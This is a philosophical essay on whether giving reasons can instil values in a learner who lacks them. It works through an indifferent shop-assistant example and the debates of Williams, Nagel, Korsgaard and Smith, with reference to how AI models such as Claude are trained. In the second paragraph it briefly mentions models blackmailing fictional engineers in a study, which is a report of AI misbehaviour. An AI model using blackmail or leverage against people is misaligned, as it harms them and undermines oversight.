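# Can justifications teach a learner values it does not already hold?

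## What does it mean to learn values from justifications, and why might that be circular?

Teaching by justification means giving a learner the reasons for a value, in the hope that the learner will come to hold the value because of them. Parents do it when they follow "don't hit your brother" with "it hurts him", and so do schoolteachers and people who train nurses or soldiers. The main objection is that a reason persuades only someone who already cares about what it mentions. A child who doesn't mind his brother's pain learns only that hitting hurts, which he probably knew. If the objection is right, teaching by justification is circular, because it works only if the learner already holds the value being taught.

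The answer matters to people who train AI systems because some of them now teach values through justifications. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved from a simple list of principles towards teaching its models why they should act in certain ways. If reasons work only on a model that already holds the value, explanation alone will not fix failures such as models blackmailing fictional engineers, which *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point.

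### The indifferent learner

Suppose a shop takes on a new assistant, human or machine, that cares about doing its job and being accurate but doesn't care about strangers. (Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) expresses the hope for a different kind of model, one that is good at its job and also cares about the world.) The shop sells a heater with a fault that will burn whoever uses it. The manager wants the assistant to stop selling the heater, and also to become the kind of seller that wouldn't want to sell it.

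She could pay the assistant a bonus for every faulty heater it pulls from the shelf. That ties the behaviour to something the assistant already wants, and the behaviour may stop when the bonuses do. She could pull faulty heaters herself while the assistant watches, but it would have to guess why, and might conclude that she dislikes the brand. She could give an order, which an assistant that cares about its job will obey, but an order about heaters may not cover a kettle with a frayed cord. Or she could give a reason with the order, such as "Don't sell it, because it will burn the buyer."

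The "because" clause is a justification, a reason offered to show that an action, a rule or a value is right. A learner that accepts it can go beyond the instruction and work out that the kettle should go too, and that a repaired heater may come back. But the assistant can also take the same words as a hint about what the manager checks, or as a warning about lawsuits. It then pulls the heater for that reason, and an observer sees nothing wrong.

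Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it motivates anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Like her, the assistant that pulls the heater for fear of a lawsuit does the right thing, but the consideration that makes it right is not among its motivating reasons.

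A reason can also explain an action without being either of these. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She was faithful, but the fact that he believed otherwise explains the killing. Similarly, after enough bonuses, the assistant may pull faulty heaters out of habit. The past bonuses would then explain its conduct, even though it doesn't consider them when deciding what to do.

The manager who offers a justification wants the burn itself to become the assistant's motivating reason. That would happen reliably only if the assistant cared about buyers. To care about something, or value it, is to have a lasting disposition to attend to it, respond to what happens to it and treat facts about it as reasons. Merely wanting buyers to stay unharmed is not enough, because the assistant might want this only because it likes a clean accident record, and then a burn that nobody reported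 wouldn't bother it. A seller who cared would be alarmed to find that the heater had been sold, and relieved to hear that the buyer never plugged it in.

### Knowing a value and holding it

The phrase "value learning" covers both coming to represent a value and coming to hold it, and the objection depends on the difference between them. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, discusses two cases from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that show how large this difference can be. In one, an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his own law asks what he should do, and a Catholic friend who is an expert in Rabbinical law tells him. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend off a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater gives both the verdict and the reason for it, but he does not believe that meat is a reason against eating anything.

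When the Catholic expert says "you ought to do this", McBride takes him to mean that you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to live by Orthodox Judaism, you do this. The "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so you can comply either by doing the act or by giving up the intention. McBride rejects the reading "if you intend to live by Orthodox Judaism, then you ought to do this", because it would let anyone create a real obligation for himself just by forming an intention.

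The indifferent learner can read the manager's justification the same way, as the conditional "If you intend to act as people who care about strangers do, don't sell the heater." It can accept this conditional without forming the intention.

There seems to be no limit in principle to how good such a learner could get. It could rank burns above scratches, foresee the exceptions and write the shop's safety manual. McBride allows that working out what Rabbinical law requires may involve moral judgment. Even if hard cases call for moral judgment that only an insider has, an outsider can ask how a thoughtful insider would judge, as the Catholic expert presumably does whenever a new question comes up.

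In AI research, "value learning" often means learning about values. The wiki article *Value Learning* describes a proposal for an agent that starts with a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which scores outcomes by how good they are. The agent assigns each function a probability based on its history of interactions. It can then rate an action by averaging the scores it expects the action to receive from all the functions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent learns these probabilities from experience, but the designer supplies the rule that it should act on them.

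A system can know the reasons for a value without holding that value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some of them from others. Suppose a man values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine might infer that he would not value it if he knew the truth, and still not care about his health. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* draws the same distinction for present-day models, which have to understand early in training what "honesty" means and could understand it without being honest.

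*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a separate difficulty with learning values by observation. Watching people yields facts about what they value, but the paper denies that such facts can by themselves yield an "ought". An assistant that watches the manager learns that people here don't sell faulty heaters. Her justification at least addresses whether they are right not to, though it may still not persuade the assistant.

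### The dilemma

In numbered form, the objection runs as follows.

1. A justification moves a learner only through something that the learner already cares about.
2. Either the learner already cares about the value that the teacher wants to instil, or it cares about nothing relevant to the justification.
3. If it already cares about that value, the justification has instilled nothing new.
4. If it cares about nothing relevant, the justification is inert.
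5. So no justification ever instils a value.

The circularity is in the teaching, not in the manager's argument. "It will burn the buyer, so don't sell it" does not assume its own conclusion, but it relies on the unstated premise that burning a stranger counts against a sale. An indifferent assistant doesn't hold that value. If the manager states the premise, the assistant will only learn another fact about her moral code.

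Premise 1 draws on an ordinary observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) imagines a couple, Max and Caroline, deciding whether to eat at the Alcove. Caroline mentions that its onion rings are the size of doughnuts, Max mentions the parking, and both feel some pull each way. Nobody would expect the remark about onion rings to persuade someone who can't stand them, or to give that person a taste for them. The general doctrine behind this observation is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never motivate without a desire. The manager's remark gives the assistant a belief about a heater. If the doctrine is true, that belief can't motivate the assistant without a relevant desire, and the assistant has none that concerns the buyer's skin.

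The premise is about what moves people, so one can accept it and still hold that the burn is a normative reason for the assistant not to sell, even though it doesn't move the assistant. But that doesn't help the manager, who needs the assistant to act on the reason.

Premise 3 is true, but it understates what justification can do. If the assistant had cared about buyers but not known about the fault, her remark would have stopped the sale. It would have changed the assistant's beliefs and conduct but not its values.

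### Three readings of "presupposes"

The argument is open to attack at premise 2, which leaves out learners who do not yet hold the value in question but care about something relevant to it. Most learners are probably like this. How much the omission matters depends on what it means for a justification to "presuppose" a value.

On the strong reading, a justification works only on a learner who already holds the value the teacher wants to instil. The manager would then have no reason to offer justifications until the assistant cares about buyers, and she would have to make the assistant care by other means, such as bonuses or example. After that, reasons would be useful for explaining which heaters are dangerous.

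The weak reading requires only that the learner care about something to which the justification can connect. The indifferent assistant does care about accuracy, so the manager could point out that the label "safe for home use" is false. That might well stop the sale, but the assistant would still be content to sell the same heater if it were relabeled "will burn you". If the assistant were fond of a colleague who once hurt her hand on such a heater, the manager could say "The buyer's hand is just like hers", which would connect with something much closer to concern for strangers. Teaching by reasons can succeed on this reading, but the teacher has to find out what the learner cares about, and some learners may care about nothing suitable. The weak reading fits Bernard Williams's view that people have reason to do only what sound deliberation could reach from their existing motivations.

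On the formal reading, the learner needs no particular concern, only a general disposition to reason, which includes drawing inferences and caring whether it can justify its conduct. Christine Korsgaard holds a view of this type. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent counts as rational only if its motivation consistently follows general principles that make up its conception of its own practical identity. If concern for strangers follows from principles that every rational agent must have, a teacher can in principle teach it to any rational learner, and an assistant that is indifferent to the burn has reasoned badly.

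But "caring whether it can justify its conduct" may not be as formal as it looks, because the assistant must care about justifying its conduct to someone. If it wants to justify itself only to the manager, it has only its old concern for the job. If it wants to justify itself to everyone its conduct affects, it has to consider the buyer, and then something very like concern for strangers is already part of what it needs in order to reason. Anyone who defends the formal reading needs to explain how to avoid both results.

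### Replacing, developing and refining a value

A defender of the dilemma can reply that the weak reading amounts to the strong one. If the appeal to accuracy stopped the sale, then the learner already valued accuracy, and withholding the heater is just a new means to it. Some cases do fit this description. An assistant that wants a key because it opens the stockroom will lose interest when the lock changes, and nobody would call that a change of values. But as a general argument, the reply is too easy to make. Whatever new concern people develop, one can always name something broader that they wanted before, perhaps pleasure, and call the concern a means to it. That description would have fitted just as well if they had come to care about something else, so it is poor evidence that they acquired no new value.

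It also matters which change the teacher wants. Refining a value means coming to hold a more detailed version of it. An assistant that thinks honesty means not stating falsehoods may come to see that silence about a fault also deceives the buyer. Even the strong reading allows this, since the learner already values honesty and the justification shows what honesty involves. Much everyday moral teaching may be refinement, and someone who accepts the dilemma can grant that it works. Refinement is not trivial, because the assistant could have settled on a narrower idea of honesty that requires the label to be true but leaves the buyer responsible for finding out anything else.

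Replacement means giving up an old value and adopting a new one in its place. Suppose the assistant held, as a matter of principle, that buyers must look after themselves, because it believed they can always spot a faulty heater. The manager can show that they can't. Her argument may well lead the assistant to give up the principle, much as the smoker would stop valuing cigarettes if he learned what they do to him. That would remove an obstacle to caring about buyers, but whether the assistant would then come to care about them is a separate question.

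Development adds a value without changing the existing ones. The indifferent learner needs this because it has no view about strangers to correct and no concern for them to sharpen. On the strong reading, a justification cannot add a value. On the weak reading, it can, but only if the learner already has a closely enough related concern, and caring about accurate labels may not be close enough.

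## Can a reason move someone who does not care?

The dilemma's first premise was that a justification moves a learner only through something the learner already cares about. Much of the support for this premise comes from the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that motivation requires desire and that belief alone is not enough. Scholars dispute whether David Hume himself held this view. "Desire" here includes anything from a craving for a cigarette to a settled wish that one's daughter should do well.

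### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

The usual argument for the theory starts from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. If the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to correct the list. If the detective has written butter, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to change when it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because whoever has it tries to change the world to match. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

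Michael Smith used the contrast to argue that action requires desire. Someone who acts has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to change to fit. Beliefs are not such states, so anyone who acts must also be in a state with the opposite direction of fit. Smith calls any state of this kind a "desire".

Some critics reply that one state could have both directions of fit. The conviction that one mustn't burn people might respond to evidence and also motivate whoever holds it. But the argument has a more serious limit for the dilemma. Even if it is sound, it shows only that the assistant has a desire when it pulls the heater from the shelf, not where the desire came from. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, reviews several philosophers' objection that deliberation might itself produce new desires that don't derive from any earlier one. Hearing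 about the burn might cause the assistant to want the buyer unharmed. It would then act on a desire, as the theory requires, but one it didn't have before the manager spoke. Direction of fit therefore doesn't support the word "already" in Premise 1.

A Humean who wants to keep the word has to add that beliefs produce desires only with the help of earlier desires. That is a claim about causes, and Hume insisted that we learn about causes only from experience. Jay Wallace, whom Finlay quotes, makes the same point against anyone who treats the claim as obvious. Whether a remark can create a concern without drawing on earlier desires therefore depends on how actual learners work.

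The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another Humean reply, that nobody can desire at will, so a person hasn't responded to a reason voluntarily if it merely causes a new desire in her. This may matter for a theory of rational action, but it needn't worry the manager. She wants the assistant to come to care about buyers, and few people chose what they care about.

### Williams on internal reasons

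In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams distinguished two interpretations of the claim that someone "has a reason" to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false unless she has some motive that the action would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are.

Williams thought the simplest internal account, which would tie each reason to a desire, needed correcting, first to deal with false beliefs. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire and belief would explain why he drank it, but it would be odd to say they gave him a reason to drink petrol. Someone can also have a reason without knowing it. If the assistant cares about its job, it may have a reason to pull the heater even though nobody has told it about the fault.

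Williams then widened the list of motives. A person's motivational set includes everything in her that can move her, such as personal loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. None of these has to be selfish. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* uses the formula from Williams's later papers, which says that someone has a reason to do a thing only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from her motivational set to the conclusion that she should do it. Finlay explains sound deliberation as valid and fully imaginative thinking that starts from beliefs free of error.

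Williams accepted an unwelcome consequence of this condition. If a man is nasty to his wife and no sound deliberation from his actual motives would lead him to be nicer, he has no reason to be nicer. We can still call him cruel or selfish.

His argument that all reasons are internal uses Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. If his family know this and still insist that there is a reason for him to join, they must mean an external one.

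Williams asked how such a reason could explain anything Owen did. A reason for action must be something a person could act on, and if he did, it would help explain the action. But if family honour was a reason for Owen to enlist, it was one even when he had no inclination to, so it can't by itself explain his enlisting. Something in Owen has to change, and presumably he comes to believe that family honour is a reason. Williams granted that a man who believes this is disposed to act on it. But that disposition is then part of his motivational set, so the reason is no longer purely external.

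The case for external reasons therefore depends on how Owen acquires the belief. His family's rhetoric might persuade him, but this wouldn't show that they were right. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach the belief by deliberating correctly, whatever motives he had at the start, and Williams objected that Owen would then have nothing to deliberate from. If a rational route did lead from his old motives to the new one, his reason was internal from the beginning. Williams called the suggestion that Owen is irrational "bluff", and concluded that statements of external reasons are false or incoherent, or else misleading ways to make some other point, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

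Many readers will side with Owen against his family and with the manager against her assistant. Williams's account treats the two cases alike. In both, someone tells a listener that a consideration counts, but it connects to nothing the listener cares about.

### The classical argument and Finlay's alternative

Philosophers often condense Williams's case into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical argument:

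1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for her to be motivated to do it for that reason.
2. She can be motivated to do it only if she has a desire that could produce the motivation.
3. So if someone has a reason to do something, she has a desire that doing it would serve.

The second premise is the Humean theory, so anyone who thinks that beliefs can motivate by themselves will reject it. The word "possible" is also ambiguous. If it means only that a decent version of the assistant would be moved by the burn, the first premise is plausible but the second is not, because the decent version might be moved by a concern that the actual assistant lacks. If it means that the actual assistant would be moved, given its current attitudes, the second premise looks more plausible. But the first then amounts to the claim that all reasons depend on the agent's existing attitudes,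 which the argument was supposed to prove.

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, finds a similar slide in Williams's own text. Williams wrote that nothing can explain an intentional action except something that motivates the agent to do it, which sounds like a truism. Cohon argues that Williams needs it to mean that the action must serve some member of the agent's motivational set, and she doubts that this is true. A man packs himself a lunch, as he does every evening, although he knows he will be eating in a restaurant the next day. Someone else, charmed by a candidate's personality, votes for him without wanting him to have the job. Both act on purpose, but neither act furthers anything the agent wants. These cases count against Williams's premise, but they don't help the manager much. She could get the assistant to pull heaters by habit or by charm, but the burn still wouldn't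 have moved it.

Finlay thinks the standard objections target an argument Williams never made. On his reading, Williams started from a view about the concept of a reason. Believing that the burn is a reason for the assistant not to sell means believing that the burn explains why the assistant would be motivated not to sell if it deliberated soundly. But nothing could explain an agent's motivation independently of the agent's psychology, so no fact can be a reason for an agent independently of that psychology.

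This version doesn't need the Humean theory, because a mere disposition to be moved can explain an action as well as a desire can. It also allows that a belief about reasons can motivate. Owen might come to believe that the family tradition is a reason to enlist, and enlist because of that belief. On this reading, Williams objects that the belief would be false, since the tradition itself would still not move him. The weak point of this version is its starting claim about the concept of a reason. One could just as well say that a reason explains why an action would be good, in which case the burn would be a reason for the assistant whatever its psychology.

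If Finlay is right, Williams conceded something that the manager can use. An assistant that trusts her judgment might accept from her that the burn counts against the sale, and stop selling for that reason. Williams mentioned people who act because a trusted authority tells them there is a reason, though they have no idea what it is. The assistant would know a little more than they do, because it knows which fact is supposed to be the reason. But its conduct would still depend on its trust in the manager, and if it came to doubt her, the burn might stop mattering to it.

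### Having no reason and being unmoved

Most of this debate is about whether the indifferent assistant *has* a reason to spare the buyer, but the dilemma depends on a different claim, that no reason anyone offers will *move* it. An externalist can accept that claim and still hold that the assistant has a reason. Brunero imagines a physician who knows that a drug will give her patient an allergic reaction, doesn't care, and prescribes it. She is still open to blame, and an externalist will take this as evidence that she had a reason not to prescribe the drug, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have talked her out of it.

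Having a reason to act is different from being moved to act. An assistant that cares about its job but doesn't know about the fault has a reason to pull the heater but isn't moved by it. Owen's family might use rhetoric to move him to do what they want without giving him what Williams would count as a reason to do it.

People probably confuse the claims because Williams linked them. On his view, the assistant has no reason to spare the buyer if no sound deliberation would lead it to do so. But this link concerns only *sound* deliberation from the assistant's current motives, and a teacher can use other means. It also leaves open how far such deliberation can go.

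So even if Williams were refuted, the manager could say only that the assistant is ignoring a reason it has. The assistant could agree and still sell the heater. Philosophers have other good grounds to care about the first claim. If an act can't be wrong unless the agent has a reason not to do it, and reasons depend on desires, then someone whose desires are monstrous enough does nothing wrong. Many people find that intolerable and give up one of the two assumptions. But whether justifications can teach a learner new values doesn't depend on which one they give up.

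According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams also thought that blame may give someone who wants other people's respect a reason to act well that he otherwise lacked. If the assistant cares what the manager thinks of it, she could try asking, "How could you sell her that?" This might stop the next sale. At first the assistant would be protecting its standing with the manager, and the buyer would benefit only because the manager cares about buyers.

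### What deliberation can do for the indifferent learner

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams described several ways in which deliberation can change what someone is motivated to do, sometimes by adding things to their motivational set or removing things from it. The indifferent assistant starts with a concern for its job and for accuracy.

Practical reasoning can look for means to what someone already wants. For Williams, a person reasons practically when he concludes that a course of action is, for example, the most convenient or economical way to get what he wants, not when he merely notices a cause and its effect. The manager might point out that burned buyers complain and don't come back, so the easiest way to do well at the job is to keep faulty stock off the shelf. The assistant would then stop selling the heaters, but might still sell one to a buyer who was about to move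 abroad.

It can also work out how to satisfy several aims together, for example by taking them in order. If it wants both good sales and truthful labels, it can send the heaters for repair this week and sell them next week. The buyer is then safe only because the schedule happened to put the repair before the sale.

When aims conflict and scheduling can't resolve the conflict, Williams allowed that a person can consider which aim matters most to her, and he didn't think this required a common unit of value. Suppose the assistant could meet its sales target only with a false label. On reflection, it might realise that it minds the falsehood more than the missed target, and this could be a real discovery about itself. But while weighing can change the balance among things the assistant cares about, it can't give weight to the buyer's hand, which the assistant doesn't care about at all.

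Specifying a vague aim gets further. In Williams's example, someone wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make for one. Dinner with friends may be the entertainment itself rather than a means to it. The assistant wants to do its job well, and "well" is at least as vague as "entertaining". The manager could suggest that a good shop assistant leaves people better off than when they came in. If the assistant accepts this, a burned buyer is a failure at the job even when nobody complains. The assistant would now care about the unreported burn and the buyer who moves abroad, which neither the appeal to complaints nor the repair schedule achieved.

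The first difficulty is that "doing the job well" could equally mean high sales within the law, and the assistant's present motives may give it no reason to prefer the manager's version. The second is that a concern that is part of the job may not extend beyond it. The assistant might take great care of everyone who comes to the counter but walk past someone lying hurt in the street outside. This attitude is much closer to caring about strangers than the original one was, but a teacher who wants the assistant to care about strangers as such would have more to do.

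The last resource is imagination. Williams thought that people sometimes want a thing only because they haven't pictured it properly, and can lose the desire once they do. Imagination can also create new desires, and he noted that other people may help by persuading us. The manager might describe the buyer reaching to turn the heater down, her skin coming away, and the weeks when she can't pick up her son. If this makes the assistant recoil from selling, sound deliberation has moved it from indifference to something like concern.

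How likely this is depends on what imagining involves. An assistant could picture the injury in exact detail, as it might picture a warehouse layout, and feel nothing about it. It would know more about burns, but its motives would be unchanged. Picturing the injury can change its motives only if the assistant is disposed to react to suffering when it pictures it vividly. Williams counted patterns of emotional reaction as part of the motivational set, so an assistant with this disposition already has something the manager can appeal to, even if it has never reacted to anyone and would sincerely report that strangers mean nothing to it. A learner's stated concerns don't show whether it has this disposition, so the manager may have to find out by trying.

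Williams admitted that this leaves the limits of deliberation unclear. He saw "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and he considered this a merit of his account. John McDowell thought that some people might come to see a reason only through a conversion, but that they could still have had the reason beforehand. The unclear boundary matters less to a teacher than to a theorist of reasons, as long as what the manager gets the assistant to imagine is true. If a true description of the burn makes the assistant care about buyers, the manager has taught it something by giving it her reasons, whether or not every step counts as rational.

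### The amoralist

Williams had considered people who care about very little in an earlier book, *Morality* (1972). The chapter, reprinted in a later edition as *The amoralist* (Williams, 1993), begins with a man in despair who asks why he should do anything. Williams doubts that anyone could argue such a man into caring about something, and says that he needs "help, or hope". One might find something that the man is prepared to care about, but Williams denies that this would be "inducing him to care by reasoning".

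Williams is discussing someone who cares about nothing in this passage, though taken alone it sounds like the dilemma's conclusion. Most of the chapter concerns the amoralist, who rejects morality but has wants and pursues them, and who may be fond of a few people. Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on the chapter, lists thoughts the amoralist must avoid to stay outside morality. He can't resent the way others treat him, in the sense of thinking they have wronged him, and he can't admire himself as an especially fine person for having seen through morality.

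The amoralist also has to be careful about affection, because caring for even one person brings him close to morality. Suppose he looks after his mother when she is ill. If someone asks him why, he will say that she is sick or that she needs him, and moral people act on the same kinds of considerations. He acts on them capriciously, only for people he likes and only when he feels like it. But he knows what it is to act because somebody needs help, so Williams thinks he is not very different psychologically from a moral person. Bringing him into morality would mean extending his imagination and sympathies to more people, not giving him a new kind of motive. Someone who cares for nobody, as Williams imagines a psychopath, offers no such starting point.

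A sceptic might say that the amoralist's motive is less like a moral person's than it looks. Perhaps he is moved because she is *his mother* and needs help. He could then consistently ignore a stranger with the same illness, just as a man can consistently love his own wife and nobody else's. This seems right about consistency, and Williams did not claim that argument could force the amoralist to extend his sympathy. But his sympathy might still spread. People who begin by caring only about their families do come to care about a neighbour once they know him, and their new concern is recognisably the same sort as the old one. Fairness is harder to explain in this way. The lecture notes include it, alongside sympathy, among the things Williams thinks morality requires, and someone could feel for every person he meets and still give his friends more than their share.

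The indifferent assistant, as first described, is worse off than the amoralist because it doesn't care about any person. Spelling out what its job involves might lead it to treat buyers well, but it has no sympathy to extend to them. If it is fond of the colleague who once hurt her hand on a heater like this one, it is in the amoralist's position. Someone who tells it "The buyer's hand is just like hers" is then asking it to feel about one more person what it already feels about somebody. The comparison might not move the assistant, but that wouldn't make it irrational. At the end of *Internal and external reasons*, Williams asked whether one can show that a purely egoistic person is irrational for not pursuing unselfish ends, and he answered "not necessarily".

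### Which reading his view supports

Williams's view is hard to reconcile with the strong reading of "presupposes", on which a justification works only on a learner who already holds the value. The amoralist doesn't value the welfare of strangers, but he could come to value it by imagining their lives, starting from his concern for his mother.

Williams also gives little support to the formal reading, on which general dispositions of reasoning are enough. He denied that an action can be rational for someone without any relation to her existing motivations. But he didn't rule the formal reading out. Finlay notes that Williams later said he basically agreed with Christine Korsgaard that if every agent has a faculty of practical reason that would lead it to respond to a certain consideration, then that consideration is an internal reason for everyone. It is a separate question whether there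 is such a faculty, as Korsgaard thinks, or whether fully informed agents would converge on the same desires, as Smith thinks.

That leaves the weak reading, on which the learner must already care about something related to the value. It fits most of what Williams wrote, though Agnes Callard objects that internalism can't account for people who are still working towards a value they don't yet have. The case of imagination also raises a difficulty for this reading. If an assistant that has never cared about anyone recoils from the description of the burn, it was disposed to react that way, but it would be odd to say that it already cared. Derek Parfit remarked that no externalist would mind conceding that people who are moved by deliberation must already have been capable of being moved by it.

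This concession is not enough to support the dilemma. If "already cares about" includes every disposition to be moved, premise 1 is close to trivial. A learner can then meet its condition without holding the value or even a related one, and the justification may still give it something new. If "cares about" keeps its ordinary meaning, premise 1 is a substantive claim about how learners come to care about things, and neither direction of fit nor Williams's argument about reasons has established it.

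## Could reasoning alone produce the concern?

Rationalists about practical reason think reasoning alone could produce the concern. On their view, an assistant that hears about the burn, understands it and reasons properly will be moved by it, whatever the assistant cared about before. Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith each argued for a version of this view.

### Nagel on prudence and altruism

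In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel accepted that anyone who acts on purpose has a desire, but he denied that the desire always comes first. Some desires, such as hunger, just come over a person. But if a hungry person finds nothing appetising in the fridge, she will want to go shopping, and her hunger and the lack of appetising food explain both this desire and the shopping itself. Nagel called this a motivated desire. When someone acts because she sees a reason to, it follows that she wants to act, but that desire may be nothing more than her being moved by the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Nagel's view that a reason to do something can explain why a person is motivated to do it with Williams's view that there is a reason only because she could be motivated.

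The desire to go shopping still traces back to hunger, so a Humean can accept that example. Prudence is a harder case. Suppose a woman learns that a tooth will ache next month unless a dentist fills it this week. She books the appointment, though nothing hurts now. A Humean will say she already wants her future self to be comfortable. But if she lacked that desire, we would still think she had a reason to book. We would think she had failed to grasp that next month is as real as this one and that she will be there for it. Nagel concluded that her desire for future comfort comes from recognising a reason, and so can't be the source of that reason.

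Nagel argued that altruism has the same structure, with other people in place of other times. Someone who can't see how a stranger's pain could matter to him is treating himself as specially real, just as someone who can't see how a future pain could matter now is treating the present as specially real. Nagel relied on the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most people would resent it as well as dislike it, because they would think the other person had a reason to stop. If someone is burning you and your pain gives him a reason to stop, it does so because it is somebody's pain, so another person's pain gives you a reason too.

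If this works, the manager can ask the assistant to imagine that someone had knowingly sold it a dangerous heater. Once the assistant agrees that the seller had a reason not to, consistency should require it to accept that it has the same reason not to sell one to someone else.

The assistant can still refuse to agree. It might dislike being burned and take care to avoid it without thinking that an indifferent seller had any reason to care. It might also hold that everyone has reason to avoid their own pain but no reason to prevent anyone else's. That principle applies to everyone and doesn't treat the buyer as less real than the assistant, but it gives the assistant no reason to spare her. The analogy with prudence looks weak here, because the woman will feel her own toothache next month, while the assistant will never feel the buyer's burn. A defender of Nagel can answer that the woman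 doesn't feel next month's toothache now either, so anyone who dismisses a pain because they don't feel it should dismiss their own future pains too. But an egoist could accept this and give up prudence.

Philosophers disagree about whether that would be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain that will come on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational, but Sharon Street defended him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses her observation that if the man's preferences change at midnight, so that he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that Tuesday, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. He then looks more like several people who don't care about each other than like one person reasoning badly. If his indifference really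 involves no mistake, reason alone doesn't supply even concern for one's own future, and Nagel can't use that concern as his model for altruism.

### Korsgaard on doubts about reason

Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) separates two doubts. Skepticism about content holds that reason can guide action only by showing us how to get what we want. Skepticism about motivation holds that reason can't move us by itself. Korsgaard argued that the second doubt always rests on the first. Hume thought that reasoning only compares ideas and traces causes, and neither will move someone who doesn't already want something. But if reason also included a principle about which ends to have, that principle would presumably move a rational person, just as she is moved to take the means to her ends.

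When the assistant hears about the burn and isn't moved, that doesn't show that reason has no bearing on the burn, because the assistant may be failing to respond rationally. Similarly, a man may want to keep his teeth, know that he must see a dentist, and still stay at home. Nearly everyone agrees that reason requires him to act on what he knows, but he isn't moved. Korsgaard mentions rage, grief, depression and illness among the things that can have this effect. Nobody infers from such cases that reason doesn't require people to take the means to their ends.

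Korsgaard requires that a practical reason motivate us insofar as we are rational. *Normativity and the Will*, a review of Jay Wallace's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees with Wallace that such a requirement leads to Humean conclusions only if we also assume that all motivation traces back to desires that reason doesn't guide.

Korsgaard also argued against instrumentalism, the view that reason concerns only means. *Practical Nihilism* describes how she places the instrumentalist between a nihilist, who recognises no practical reasons, and a Kantian, who recognises reasons that don't depend on one's ends. She claims that any argument that takes us from nihilism to instrumentalism would also take us to the Kantian view. The indifferent assistant already fits means to ends. If she is right, it can't consistently treat doing so as a demand of reason and dismiss everything else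 as sentiment.

Even so, the 1986 paper shows only that the assistant might be irrational. It answers an objection to the idea that reason requires concern for strangers, but it doesn't supply the principle that would require it. Korsgaard later looked for such a principle in what it is to act at all. Wallace (2001) rejects arguments that genuine agency presupposes a commitment to normative principles, because people can commit themselves to ends they don't really endorse. The assistant could decide to keep selling the heater without thinking that anything makes this right, and its decision would then lack the commitment that an argument for the buyer's safety was supposed to start from.

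Even if Korsgaard were entirely right, the manager would still need a way to make the assistant more rational. Further reasons may help the assistant no more than good dental advice helps the man at home.

### Smith and the convergence of desires

Smith, who used direction of fit to argue that all action requires desire, nevertheless thought that everyone has the same reasons in the same circumstances. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that what someone has reason to do is what a fully informed and coherent version of her would want her to do in her actual situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates a case, which Smith took from Gary Watson, that shows why the actual situation matters. The loser of a squash match is so angry that he might smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. A fully rational loser would not feel this rage and could cross the court to shake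 hands. But he would want the angry man to stay where he is, so the angry man has reason to stay there.

Smith also explained how a belief could produce a desire. Suppose the assistant comes to believe that a fully informed and coherent version of itself would want it not to sell the heater, but it lacks that desire. Its desires then fall short by its own standard, and a mind disposed towards coherence will tend to acquire the missing desire. It doesn't first need to want to be coherent, just as a person can draw a conclusion without first wanting to be logical.

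This new desire has to be a direct concern for the buyer. Smith thought that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of those they love, and that someone whose only moral motive is to do whatever turns out to be right has made a fetish of morality. He would therefore expect a coherent assistant to want the buyer unharmed. But the assistant might acquire only a wish to do what its better self would advise, and then the burn would matter to it only because of that advice. Which desire a mind would acquire depends on how that mind works, and we can't learn that from a definition of coherence.

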